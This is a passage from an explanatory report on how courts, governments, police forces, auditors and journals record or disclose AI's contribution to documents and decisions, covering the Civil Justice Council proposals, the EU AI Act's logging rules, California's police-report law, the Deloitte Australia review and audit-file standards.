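Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks these cases, has found that they decreased worldwide in 2026. Henderson reports that Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models. He doesn't attribute the decrease to court rules. The decrease is hard to reconcile with the American figures, in which 2026 accounts for more than 40% of a three-year total, though the two counts cover different places and may cover different months.

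### Why England would treat evidence differently

Judges cannot test a witness's memory by looking something up. This limit shaped the Civil Justice Council's final report on AI in court documents, published on 29 October 2026. The council, an advisory body for the civil courts of England and Wales, had set up a working group in January 2025 to decide whether lawyers needed new rules, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. By the time the group opened its public consultation in February 2026, several lawyers had cited non-existent legal authorities after using AI. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* also mentions a senior judge's warning that lawyers must use AI with appropriate oversight.

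The working group recommends that lawyers not have to make a general declaration of AI use for advocacy documents, such as statements of case (which set out a claim or defence) and skeleton arguments (written outlines of what a lawyer will argue). The lawyers named on these documents would remain responsible for them under their existing professional duties. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, they also would not have to name their AI tools or ask the court's permission to use them.

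Witnesses of fact, who testify to what they saw or did, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group wants evidence to be in the witness's own words. Suppose a witness remembers a van "going quite fast", and a writing tool changes this to "travelling well above the speed limit". The change could decide the case, and nobody could spot it by reading the statement. Cross-examination might expose it, but by then the witness will have read the statement several times and may remember the van that way. Respondents to the group's consultation worried that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", Local Government Lawyer reported.

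Experts fall between witnesses and advocates. Others can test an expert's reasoning only if they know how the expert reached the opinion. The working group therefore recommends that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the court and the opposing parties to scrutinise the evidence. An engineer who let a model choose which past bridge failures to compare with the one in dispute would have to disclose that, and the other side could then ask what the model had left out.

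Of all the rules described so far, the one for experts would reveal the most about who reasoned. A witness's declaration is informative too, but in a negative way. It assures the judge that AI shaped nothing of substance, and without the earlier drafts there is little a judge can do to check it. (Whether people make such declarations truthfully is a separate problem.)

The distinction between evidence and argument was already in the interim report of February 2026. Whittaker, in *Court documents and AI*, summarised its principle as requiring a declaration where AI had generated evidence that the court was being asked to rely on. As Morgan explained in *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, the group wanted legal representatives to declare that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements. The main change in the final report is to move this duty to the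 witness. That makes some sense, because a lawyer may not know that a witness ran a draft through a chatbot at home, but it also requires a difficult legal judgment from somebody who may never have been to court.

It is unclear what the word "influenced" covers. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers saying that even routine preparation and research might count. A solicitor might have a model summarise two thousand emails, draw up questions from the summary and put them to the witness, who answers from memory. Every word is the witness's own, but the model has affected which events the statement covers. The working group stressed that the declaration concerns the result of using AI, whatever the tool. This suggests that a witness could safely use software to transcribe an interview, but it doesn't settle whether the solicitor's use of the model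 would count.

Briefs also make claims about evidence, which blurs the line between evidence and argument. The invented testimony in New Mexico appeared in a brief, and the English proposals would not require a declaration for one. But anyone could catch the invention by reading the trial record, so a duty to check seems to be the right remedy.

These are still only recommendations. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction, which supplements the court rules, and the rules themselves would need amending to add the experts' declaration (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). The working group also called for urgent work on people who represent themselves, who fell outside its terms of reference and have no professional regulator. Some judges may act before the committee does. In November a UK judge instructed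 expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

### When the evidence comes from a machine

American federal rulemakers have been working on a different situation, in which a party offers a program's output as evidence without an expert to explain it. For example, a party might offer a software estimate of a van's speed based on security footage. If an engineer gave the same estimate in court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party that submits only the software's estimate might avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the Rule 702 requirements to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

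The effort has stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on litigators, slow rulemaking for a fast-changing technology, and how to define AI, and reports that officials were moving towards shelving the project. The definition is a real obstacle because a thermometer is presumably a simple instrument and a language model is not, but much forensic software falls between them. The rule would also burden litigators because a party will usually need an expert to show that a program is reliable. Rule 702 already applies to that expert's testimony, so it is unclear how much the new rule would add.

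It could still produce a useful record. To meet the requirements, the party offering the speed estimate would have to show what footage went into the software, how the method worked and why it suited this footage. Those details resemble the machine's part of a process log, but they would not necessarily include the human part, such as whether somebody ran the software five times and submitted the highest speed.

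### What judges disclose about their own use

Judges are expected to disclose less about their own AI use. Under guidance the judiciary reissued in October 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but they generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Judges and their staff in the US federal courts were asked, in interim guidance from July 2025, to consider whether they should disclose AI use.

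There is a case for not requiring judges to disclose AI use, because they give their reasons in public and an appeal court can test those reasons much as a judge tests a lawyer's argument. But judges also decide which witnesses to believe, and an appeal court that never saw a witness will usually defer to the judge. If a model's summary of the testimony shaped that decision, the losing side would want to know, but the judgment might not mention it.

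Two American cases show how such use now comes to light. In 2025 the federal judges Julien Neals, in New Jersey, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Senator Charles Grassley asked both for an explanation. In October the judges replied that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. They said both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers had found the errors by comparing the rulings with the case law and the record, just as they would catch a fake citation in a brief. They could not have learned from the rulings that a draft had skipped review, because each ruling carried the judge's name like any other.

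## What must public bodies record when AI helps them decide?

People who lose a public benefit seldom receive an explanation as full as a court's judgment. Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores disability claims, and a caseworker rejects a claim that scored poorly. The office could record details of the system (who made it, what it is for and what data it uses), the individual decision (the claimant's score and the outcome), or what the caseworker did with the score. Governments mostly require records of the system. Hardly any rule requires a record of what the caseworker did with the score, although the claimant would learn the most from it.

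### What the EU's logs contain

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as policing, hiring, migration and access to public benefits, so it would probably include the scoring software. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These include events that help people notice when a system has become a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help its maker and users monitor how it runs. A log of the time, software version and score for each claim might well meet this requirement. Such a log would record the AI's part in each decision but would not have to mention the caseworker.

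Article 12 goes further for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Logs from such a system must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result. Logs must name the verifiers because Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The log would not have to show what the verifiers compared, how long they took, or whether one of them had at first disagreed.

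*Article 19*, in activeMind.legal's copy, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so the benefits office may have nothing to keep if the scoring software runs on the supplier's servers. Six months is also short for a benefits dispute. The period must suit the system's purpose, so a claimant has some ground to argue for longer, and other laws may require longer too. But a claimant who appeals in the eighth month could find that the office has deleted the log in the belief that it was allowed to.

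Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Overseers don't have to record what they did. Police who use biometric software to search footage after the event have to record more, documenting each use in the relevant police file and reporting on their use every year. In most cases they also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest.

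The EU AI Act's *Article 86* is the only provision that directly concerns AI's part in a particular decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. But the deployer writes this explanation on request, perhaps months later, and no rule requires it to take notes when it makes the decision, so Brandes's worry about reasons given after the decision fully applies. If it replied that the score was one of several factors the caseworker considered, neither the claimant nor the deployer's own managers could check that without a note made at the time.

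### When the EU duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, a few days before the first were due to begin. Its stated reasons are delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the old and new dates side by side.

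| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) for Annex III uses, such as benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| The same for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Explanations (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

An "older" system is one already on the market or in use when the main duties begin. The 2030 deadline has not moved, but it now applies to more systems. A benefits office that installs its scoring software in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the day of installation.

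The Act postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86, which lets claimants demand an explanation of such a system. Lawyers could argue either way about whether claimants can use this right before any system has to count as high-risk. If they can, the office must give explanations sixteen months before it has to keep any logs to base them on.

Some Annex III systems will never have to keep logs, because their providers can treat them as not high-risk. A provider can do this if the system does not profile people and only prepares material for a human assessment or improves work a person has already finished. Software that sorts and summarises a claimant's letters might qualify, although the summary could determine which symptoms the caseworker notices. The provider must document why the system is not high-risk, and national authorities can ask for that assessment.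 The July amendments reduced what the provider must enter about such a system in the EU's database.

### Canada's overrides and Britain's register

Canada's federal rules are older and cover more of the human role in decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019, applies to any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that support the decision at any point, so the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. As the directive stood in 2024, departments had to document their systems' decisions, disclose that they used a system, and tell people how to challenge the result. At the two highest of the directive's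 four impact levels, a person had to make the final decision.

Departments determine their level by filling in a questionnaire. A copy on GCcollab, a collaboration site for Canadian public servants, includes a long set of questions about audit trails. A department must say whether the trail captures every recommendation the system makes and identifies the system version used for each decision and the authorised decision-maker. It must also say whether it has a process for logging overrides, cases where an official departs from the system's recommendation.

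The override log is the closest thing in these general rules to a record of the official's own judgment, but it records only the cases where the caseworker rejects the software's score. When the caseworker accepts the score, the log doesn't show whether they spent an hour on the medical evidence or no time at all. The questions also cover only the instances of overriding, so a department could log every override without recording any reasons.

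The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77. The audit trail questions count as mitigation. A department may answer no to them and still go ahead, but it loses points. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%, so it can lose up to 15 mitigation points and still get the reduction.

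The discount can move a system to a lower level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III, where the 2024 directive reserved the final decision for a person. With the discount it has 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where the directive allowed decisions without direct human involvement. Good audit trails can therefore help a department qualify to remove the official whose overrides they were supposed to record. One defence of the rule is that well-managed systems may need less supervision, but a log of overrides is of little use if no official reviews the decisions.

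Departments must publish the final results of the questionnaire, so outsiders can see which safeguards a department says it has. They can also consult the federal AI register, released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on the register, from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results. The study found that 86% of the systems serve internal work, and that the entries consistently obscure the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate the systems. The study examined only the register, and departments may well keep better records internally, but a claimant who looks up the scoring software there would not find out what caseworkers are supposed to do when they doubt a score.

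Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Each published record describes the tool's purpose, supplier and data, how staff use its output, what human review takes place, and how people can appeal. The record covers the general process rather than individual decisions. Even if it describes caseworkers reviewing every score, it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed a particular claimant's.

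Departments were slow to publish records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 on the public site in January 2025, almost a year after the government made the standard mandatory. Canada's register has 409 entries, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the Canadian one includes hundreds of internal tools that the British standard would mostly leave out.

### The police report and its first draft

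California has come closer than any of these governments to requiring a record of who wrote what, though only for police reports. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, passed as SB 524, requires police forces to have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly by AI. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* gives Axon's Draft One as an example of the tools the law covers. Draft One turns audio from an officer's body camera into a written narrative.

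Under the law, the report must name every AI program the officer used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The force must keep the first draft, which the law defines as the text that AI produced alone, for as long as it keeps the report itself. An audit trail must also identify the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report.

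The first draft is the most important record to keep. If the AI wrote that a driver "reached for the glove box" and the signed report says "towards the floor", a defence lawyer with both versions can ask the officer in court why the wording changed and what the footage shows. The EFF, a digital rights group, supported the bill, arguing that the draft would make it easier to see which portions AI wrote and which the officer wrote. Keeping original drafts was a real change for Draft One, which Axon had designed not to keep them.

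Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, gave a broader reason in a California Senate press release, saying that police narratives too often become the default truth even when they contain errors or biases. If so, an error in the AI's draft that the officer misses in review could still affect the defendant's case at trial.

California lawmakers weakened the bill's record-keeping requirements before passing it. An earlier version would have required police forces to keep all drafts. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), the Assembly limited some provisions to first drafts and narrowed the audit trail. Under the narrower rules, an officer who disliked the first draft could have the AI write another and sign it after changing two words. Anyone who compared the signed report with the first draft would credit the officer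 with everything new in the AI's second draft.

The audit trail would not correct the mistake, because it does not have to include edits or times. It also would not show whether the officer watched the footage before signing. The officer may come to remember the event as the AI described it, as a witness may when a writing tool rewords their statement. The officer would then leave the AI's version unchanged in good faith, and the comparison would show no disagreement.

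One clause counts only the signed report as an officer's statement, which protects officers from being confronted with the AI's draft as their own words. This seems fair, since the officer did not write the first draft, but it also makes the signature the most important part of the record.

The law's definition of AI is also narrow. It covers systems that draft narratives from camera footage or audio, and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. It appears not to cover a general chatbot, even when an officer types in notes and pastes the answer into a report. The West Midlands intelligence report that included a nonexistent football match would also appear to fall outside the definition, even if the California law applied in England.

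### Are an official's prompts public records?

That report was advice, which rules on automated decisions mostly do not cover. The Government of Canada (2024) leaves systems that support policy decisions outside its directive and only suggests that departments comply voluntarily. The EU's high-risk list covers uses such as scoring a claim or identifying a suspect, and would not normally include a chatbot that helps a civil servant write a briefing for a minister. The relevant laws are older ones, not specific to AI, that determine which papers officials must keep and which ones the public may see.

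Journalists have begun using public records laws to obtain officials' exchanges with ChatGPT. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to get exchanges that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had had in his official capacity. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, reporters in Washington State used its public records law to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham, whose staff had used the chatbot for emails to residents and for policy documents.

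In each case officials handled prompts and answers much as they would handle emails. But the authorities chose to release the material without a court ruling, so another ministry could take a different view or rely on exemptions. British departments can withhold information about the formulation of government policy, and American federal agencies can withhold internal deliberations. A prompt such as "give me the best arguments against this option" could plausibly be withheld under either exemption, even though such prompts show where an argument came from.

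A right to see records is of no use if nobody kept them. American federal regulations require agencies to keep rough notes and preliminary drafts as records if someone other than the author received them for an official purpose and they contain unique information that helps explain how the agency formed its policy. A draft regulation with a colleague's comments will often meet both conditions. But on a literal reading, an official's exchange with a chatbot fails the first condition if no other employee has seen it, however much the chatbot's answer shaped the regulation. An agency can close this gap by choosing to treat such exchanges as records, which would be sensible because the rule assumes that officials get their outside ideas from other people.

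The law on making regulations adds a second, partly overlapping duty. An American agency that proposes a rule must usually publish the proposal, consider public comments and explain the basis of the final version. Courts also expect it to disclose the studies and data it relied on, but generally don't look at internal drafts. How this applies to AI depends on what the AI did. If a model drafts the explanation and officials adopt it, the drafting would probably remain internal, and the courts would judge the explanation on its merits. If a model sorted 40,000 comments and the agency then stated that most of them supported the rule, however, the sorting would be evidence the agency relied on. Anyone challenging the claim would need the model's instructions, its classifications and the results of any human check, much as a reader of the invented safety test needed to know how the analyst had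 drawn the sample.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Governments also buy advice, and the supplier may then hold the only record of how it produced that advice. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review that it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to produce. The review examined the rules and software behind the penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations, and it did not mention AI.

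Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read the review of automated penalties and found about twenty errors. The review credited a law professor, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that does not exist. It also misstated the law by including an invented quotation from a judgment about "robodebt", an earlier, closely related Australian scheme that unlawfully raised automated debts against people on benefits.

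The department published a corrected version in October, which cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and removed the quotation. The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools licensed and hosted by the department and based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The public learned about the AI about three months after the original report was published, and only after an outsider had found the errors.

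The late disclosure explained little. It described the AI's job as helping to assess whether the penalty system's code met its requirements. It is hard to see how that technical work would lead to a reference to a law book that does not exist. Someone may also have used a model to write or reference the legal passages, or the errors may have had another cause. A contribution log showing who or what supplied each reference could have settled this.

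It could also have helped with a more important disagreement. The department maintained that the substance of the review stood and that no recommendation had changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations because they rested on a method that Deloitte had not disclosed at first. It is hard to assess either position from the published text. If the consultants reached their conclusions from the code and the interviews and added the references afterwards, the department was probably right. If the references, or a model's account of the law, helped them reach those conclusions, replacing fourteen or more entries in the reference list was not an adequate correction.

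Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. For later contracts, Australian departments can use model clauses on suppliers' use of AI from the government's Digital Transformation Agency. With a clause requiring disclosure, readers of the July version would at least have known that AI was used. To find out what the AI contributed, the department would also need the prompts and outputs. It was unusually well placed to ask for these because the tools ran in its own cloud account.

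## What must auditors keep on file when AI does part of the work?

Auditors give investors an opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable. They must keep a file showing how they reached each conclusion, who did the work and who checked it, and regulators can inspect that file. Deloitte's report for the Australian government was consulting work, so these requirements didn't apply to it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1215* requires the file to contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That reader must also be able to tell who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when. Learnsignal's *ISA 230 Audit Documentation* describes much the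 same test in the international standard, ISA 230. The American standard dates from 2004 (Federal Register, 2004), long before anyone used a language model in an audit.

The PCAOB requires supporting papers for each step in the audit plan, because initials beside a step do not prove that anyone performed it. The team must also keep information that contradicts its conclusion, and record disagreements between its members and how it resolved them. If the file is later found to lack proof that the team did the work, an oral explanation alone will not be enough. Auditors therefore have less freedom than most officials to supply reasons after the event, which was Brandes's worry about decision records.

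The rules also cover how auditors chose what to examine. If they started at invoice 452 and took every 40th one, they only need to write that down and name the ledger, because a reader can then pick out the same invoices. A choice that a language model made is much harder to document.

### One revenue test

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, describes such a choice in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). In its hypothetical example, an audit firm wants to check whether a client has recorded its revenue correctly, and uses an AI tool to find the contracts most likely to cause trouble. Suppose the client has 1,200 contracts (the numbers here are invented).

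The model reads each contract and extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are simple, such as the word "refund". Others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually, and the model assesses each of these with a separate prompt. A calculator combines the indicators into a score. The auditor tests all 60 contracts that score above a threshold and finds two where the client recorded revenue too early. A second AI tool then drafts the conclusion, which the auditor edits and a partner approves.

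The FRC's example covers the selection of contracts. An earlier FRC document, *AI in audit* (2025), covers drafting tools. Together they would produce roughly this file:

| What a reader needs to know | If people do the work | If AI does part of it |
|---|---|---|
| How the team chose the contracts | The selection rule | The 60 contracts and their risk indicators; the firm keeps details of the tool centrally |
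| Who read the contracts, and when | The auditor's name and the date | The auditor's name for the 60; for the other 1,140, only that the team used the tool |
| Who reviewed the work | The reviewer's name and the date | The same, but nobody has to check the tool's rating of each contract |
| Who wrote the conclusion | The auditor's name | The auditor's name, perhaps with no mention of AI |

An experienced auditor could see from this file why the tool picked contract 311, but not why it passed over contract 312. Even with the firm's central records, rerunning the tool might give different scores, because a language model's answers can vary and its supplier may have updated it. The firm could avoid most of this problem by saving all 1,200 scores with the file. The FRC's example does not include the other 1,140 scores in what the auditor documents in the file.

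In the rules, "who" means a person. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), from the international board that writes ISA 230, notes that the board's standards assume even outside experts are human. So the file treats the model as equipment and credits its reading to whoever ran it, much as git blame credits a programmer with a model's code. This is reasonable for assigning responsibility, which ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes as unchanged by AI, but it is less useful for finding out whether the person or the model made a mistake.

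Drafting with AI may leave even less of a trace. The FRC does not require the file to mention a drafting tool if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about it. That works well for a paragraph that restates the tests, but the conclusion also has to explain why two errors in 60 contracts do not point to more among the rest. If the model suggested calling the errors "isolated" and the auditor left the word in, that judgment appears in the file as the auditor's. A reader can check it against the evidence, but two errors in 60 may support either view.

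Teams can also run a tool more than once. The FRC lets them decide whether to document each run or only the last, and the IAASB lists a similar question, about successive changes to a tool's settings, as unresolved. A team that writes its own prompts could keep adjusting them until the tool returned a sample small enough to test quickly. This is less of a risk in the FRC's contract example, where the firm controls the prompts. A good audit file would at least give the number of runs.

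A related dispute is whether auditors may abandon a tool that flags too much. If the tool picked out 400 contracts, the team might prefer to test an ordinary sample of 40 instead. According to the IAASB, some regulators object that auditors cannot "unsee" what a tool has shown them. The American duty to keep contradictory information seems to support this objection, at least where the flags cast doubt on the final conclusion.

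### Certifying a tool and recording its use

Firms test, or "certify", a tool before they let audit teams use it. They keep the results centrally instead of repeating them in each audit file. In the contract example, much of the confidence about the 1,140 contracts that nobody tested comes from certification. But a tool that caught 90% of the risky contracts in testing might catch only half at a client whose contracts use unusual terms, and the certificate wouldn't show that drop.

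In the FRC's example, auditors are asked to watch for signs of this while they test the selected contracts, and they may do other work on revenue too. Reading some of the contracts the tool passed over would be a more direct check. If the auditor drew 59 of them at random and found no risky ones, the 95% upper bound on the share of passed-over contracts that are risky would be about 5%, or 57 contracts, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier safety test.

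The FRC gives another example of what certification can't reveal. A tool searches a retailer's journals (entries in its accounting ledger) for possible fraud, and flags some because their values are unusual for entries with that description. The audit team finds that the values are correct, then realises that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the odd ones. It checks them and finds that the transactions were genuine but the client had described them wrongly. The tool had worked as designed on bad data, and the team discovered the wrong descriptions only because it asked why the tool had flagged those journals. The team's reasoning belongs on the audit file, since no central record could contain it.

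The IAASB reports that inspectors have found auditors do not consistently check whether the data they put into a tool is reliable and relevant, whether the tool works as designed, or whether its output serves the intended purpose. These findings cover automated tools in general.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British firms certify their tools. All of them tested tools before release, but some had no formal written policy, and only two listed a tool's limitations in their certification forms. Firms mostly relied on the person in charge of a tool to notice when it needed recertifying. They tracked usage mainly for licensing, and none formally measured whether the tools improved audits. The FRC gathered this information in 2024, when the firms were using generative AI for chatbots and similar aids and had yet to adapt their certification to AI. The review therefore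 provides little evidence of how well auditors document the tools they use now. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, attributes the lack of inspection evidence on AI largely to a one-year lag.

### What regulators have settled

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone furthest in setting out what auditors should record. Its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the March guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (the latter carries out several steps towards a goal with some independence). Under the FRC's 2025 document, the more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally, while a tool built for one client needs more documentation on that client's file. The file should normally give the tool's version, any changes the team made to it, the data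 and prompts the team entered, and how the team used the output. None of this is binding, and the FRC warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit.

The PCAOB has been slower. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that it had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed guidance on documenting AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Late that year, PCAOB staff followed with guidance on judging the reliability of electronic information. Firms believe existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*. The same article reports that the PCAOB's Technology Innovation Alliance Working Group, an advisory panel of outside experts, recommended a standard set of documentation categories.

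In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three standards on evidence and on how auditors respond to risk, but not to ISA 230. The board is also writing guides to AI tools, which will add no requirements. The guide on using these tools in individual audits is scheduled for April or May 2027, according to the board's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* page.

The IAASB has also asked whether the "experienced auditor" must have experience of the particular tool. If so, the file can be short, but few people outside the firm could follow it. Otherwise, the file must explain the tool or point to records that do. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, leans towards the fuller file. Its *Impact of AI on Auditors* calls for documentation that lets another professional understand the tool's design and use, and the data and assumptions behind it.

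### Altered files and closing dates

A detailed file also gives auditors something to alter when they expect an inspection. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million after staff altered papers from an audit of the airline Gol before an inspection and later gave false testimony. In 2019 KPMG's American firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after staff obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. In 2022 a British tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because staff had given FRC inspectors false documents about two audits, including one of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. The documents included meeting minutes that staff had written during the inspection and passed off as records from the audit.

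Auditing standards limit later changes to the audit file by setting a deadline for completing it. In the United States, the PCAOB has shortened that deadline from 45 days after the release of the audit report to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). After that, auditors may not delete anything for seven years. They may add documents, but each addition must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. British firms have 60 days, and *Audit file assembly* (2024), from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports weaknesses in how some firms meet this requirement.

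The closing date makes it easier to prove that records were falsified. If inspectors find unlabelled minutes in a closed file, they only need to show when somebody added them, not whether the meeting took place. This matters more now that a language model can write believable minutes in seconds, but inspectors can only tell when a document was added if the file is technically protected against alteration. The date also forces teams to save a model's output promptly. Running the model again a year later would produce a new answer, which wouldn't show what the auditor saw. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

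### What other institutions could copy

Other organisations could easily adopt much of this. A police force could write its assessments for an experienced commander from another force who knows nothing about the match. It could also require staff to keep evidence against their conclusion, which would have helped in Birmingham, where Cooke found that the evidence was slanted. A benefits office could close each claimant's file when it sends the decision, and label anything it adds later. Government registers of AI systems already resemble a firm's central records, so these offices mainly lack a note of how somebody used the system in a particular case.

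The "experienced auditor" is harder to copy in other fields because auditors share training and standards, so two of them can usually agree on whether a file supports a conclusion about revenue. It is much less clear who could make that judgment for a policy memo. Audit files are also confidential, and investors normally don't see them, so a claimant challenging a decision would need a right of access that auditing does not provide.

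The auditing model also depends on auditors who can lose their licences and inspectors who can demand the file. Calling a safety test of an AI model an "audit" doesn't provide either safeguard. Even with both, many audits still fall short. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of the audits that regulators around the world inspected had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26% in 2022.

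Recent American inspection results are better, but that could be because audits improved or because inspections weakened. EY's rate of deficient audits in PCAOB inspections fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the firm partly credited AI, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts the large firms' results, though it concedes that any explanation is speculative. It notes that the government has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

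Inspectors who arrive months after an audit have little besides the file from which to assess anyone's judgment. If a model read the contracts and drafted the conclusion, they need the file to show what was left for the auditor to decide. Some firms want inspectors to pay less attention to paperwork. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that RSM, an American audit firm, asked the PCAOB in May 2026 to concentrate on whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas". That is a fair request, since a team can document a bad judgment perfectly, but inspectors would still need the file to do this.

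## How do scientists record what AI contributed?

Nobody routinely inspects a scientist's working files, so readers learn about AI's part in a paper mostly from what journals require authors to disclose. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers and found that all 11 bar AI systems from being authors. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi gives the usual reasons: an AI system cannot sign over copyright, testify in a misconduct investigation or face professional sanctions for fabricating data.

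The same publishers generally require a disclosure if AI produced text, code, figures or ideas, but not if it only corrected grammar. They commonly ask for the tool's name and version, the parts of the work it affected and what it did there. Few published papers contain such a statement. Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would require disclosure only of intentional and substantial use, such as an AI analysis that affects a study's conclusions. Disclosing brainstorming would be optional, even though a study's hypothesis may come out of it.

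Many journals list who did what on each paper, using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). Its 14 roles include conceptualisation, formal analysis and writing the original draft, and journals assign them only to people.

Suppose an epidemiologist gives a language model two years of infection records from a hospital and asks why infections rose. The model proposes that they follow weekend staff shortages, chooses a statistical method and runs the analysis. The epidemiologist remembers that one ward changed how it counted infections halfway through. The model repeats the analysis without that ward, and the effect halves. The epidemiologist then writes the paper, which can credit only the epidemiologist for conceptualisation or formal analysis. A short disclosure might add that a language model "assisted with data analysis". Readers would assume that the hypothesis was the epidemiologist's,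 and would not learn that the epidemiologist's main contribution was noticing the change in counting.

Caparelli Piochi complains that current policies reduce AI use to a single checkbox, with the same requirement for a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator. The DAISY review suggests this is exaggerated, because publishers do exempt grammar checks and ask for some detail. But Caparelli Piochi is right that barring AI from authorship, without offering another way to credit it, gives researchers a reason to hide what it did. Caparelli Piochi proposes a mandatory AI contribution statement for any paper in which AI generated hypotheses or designed experiments. The statement would identify the system, its role, how people validated its work and its known limitations. Named people would also take responsibility for specific parts of the paper.

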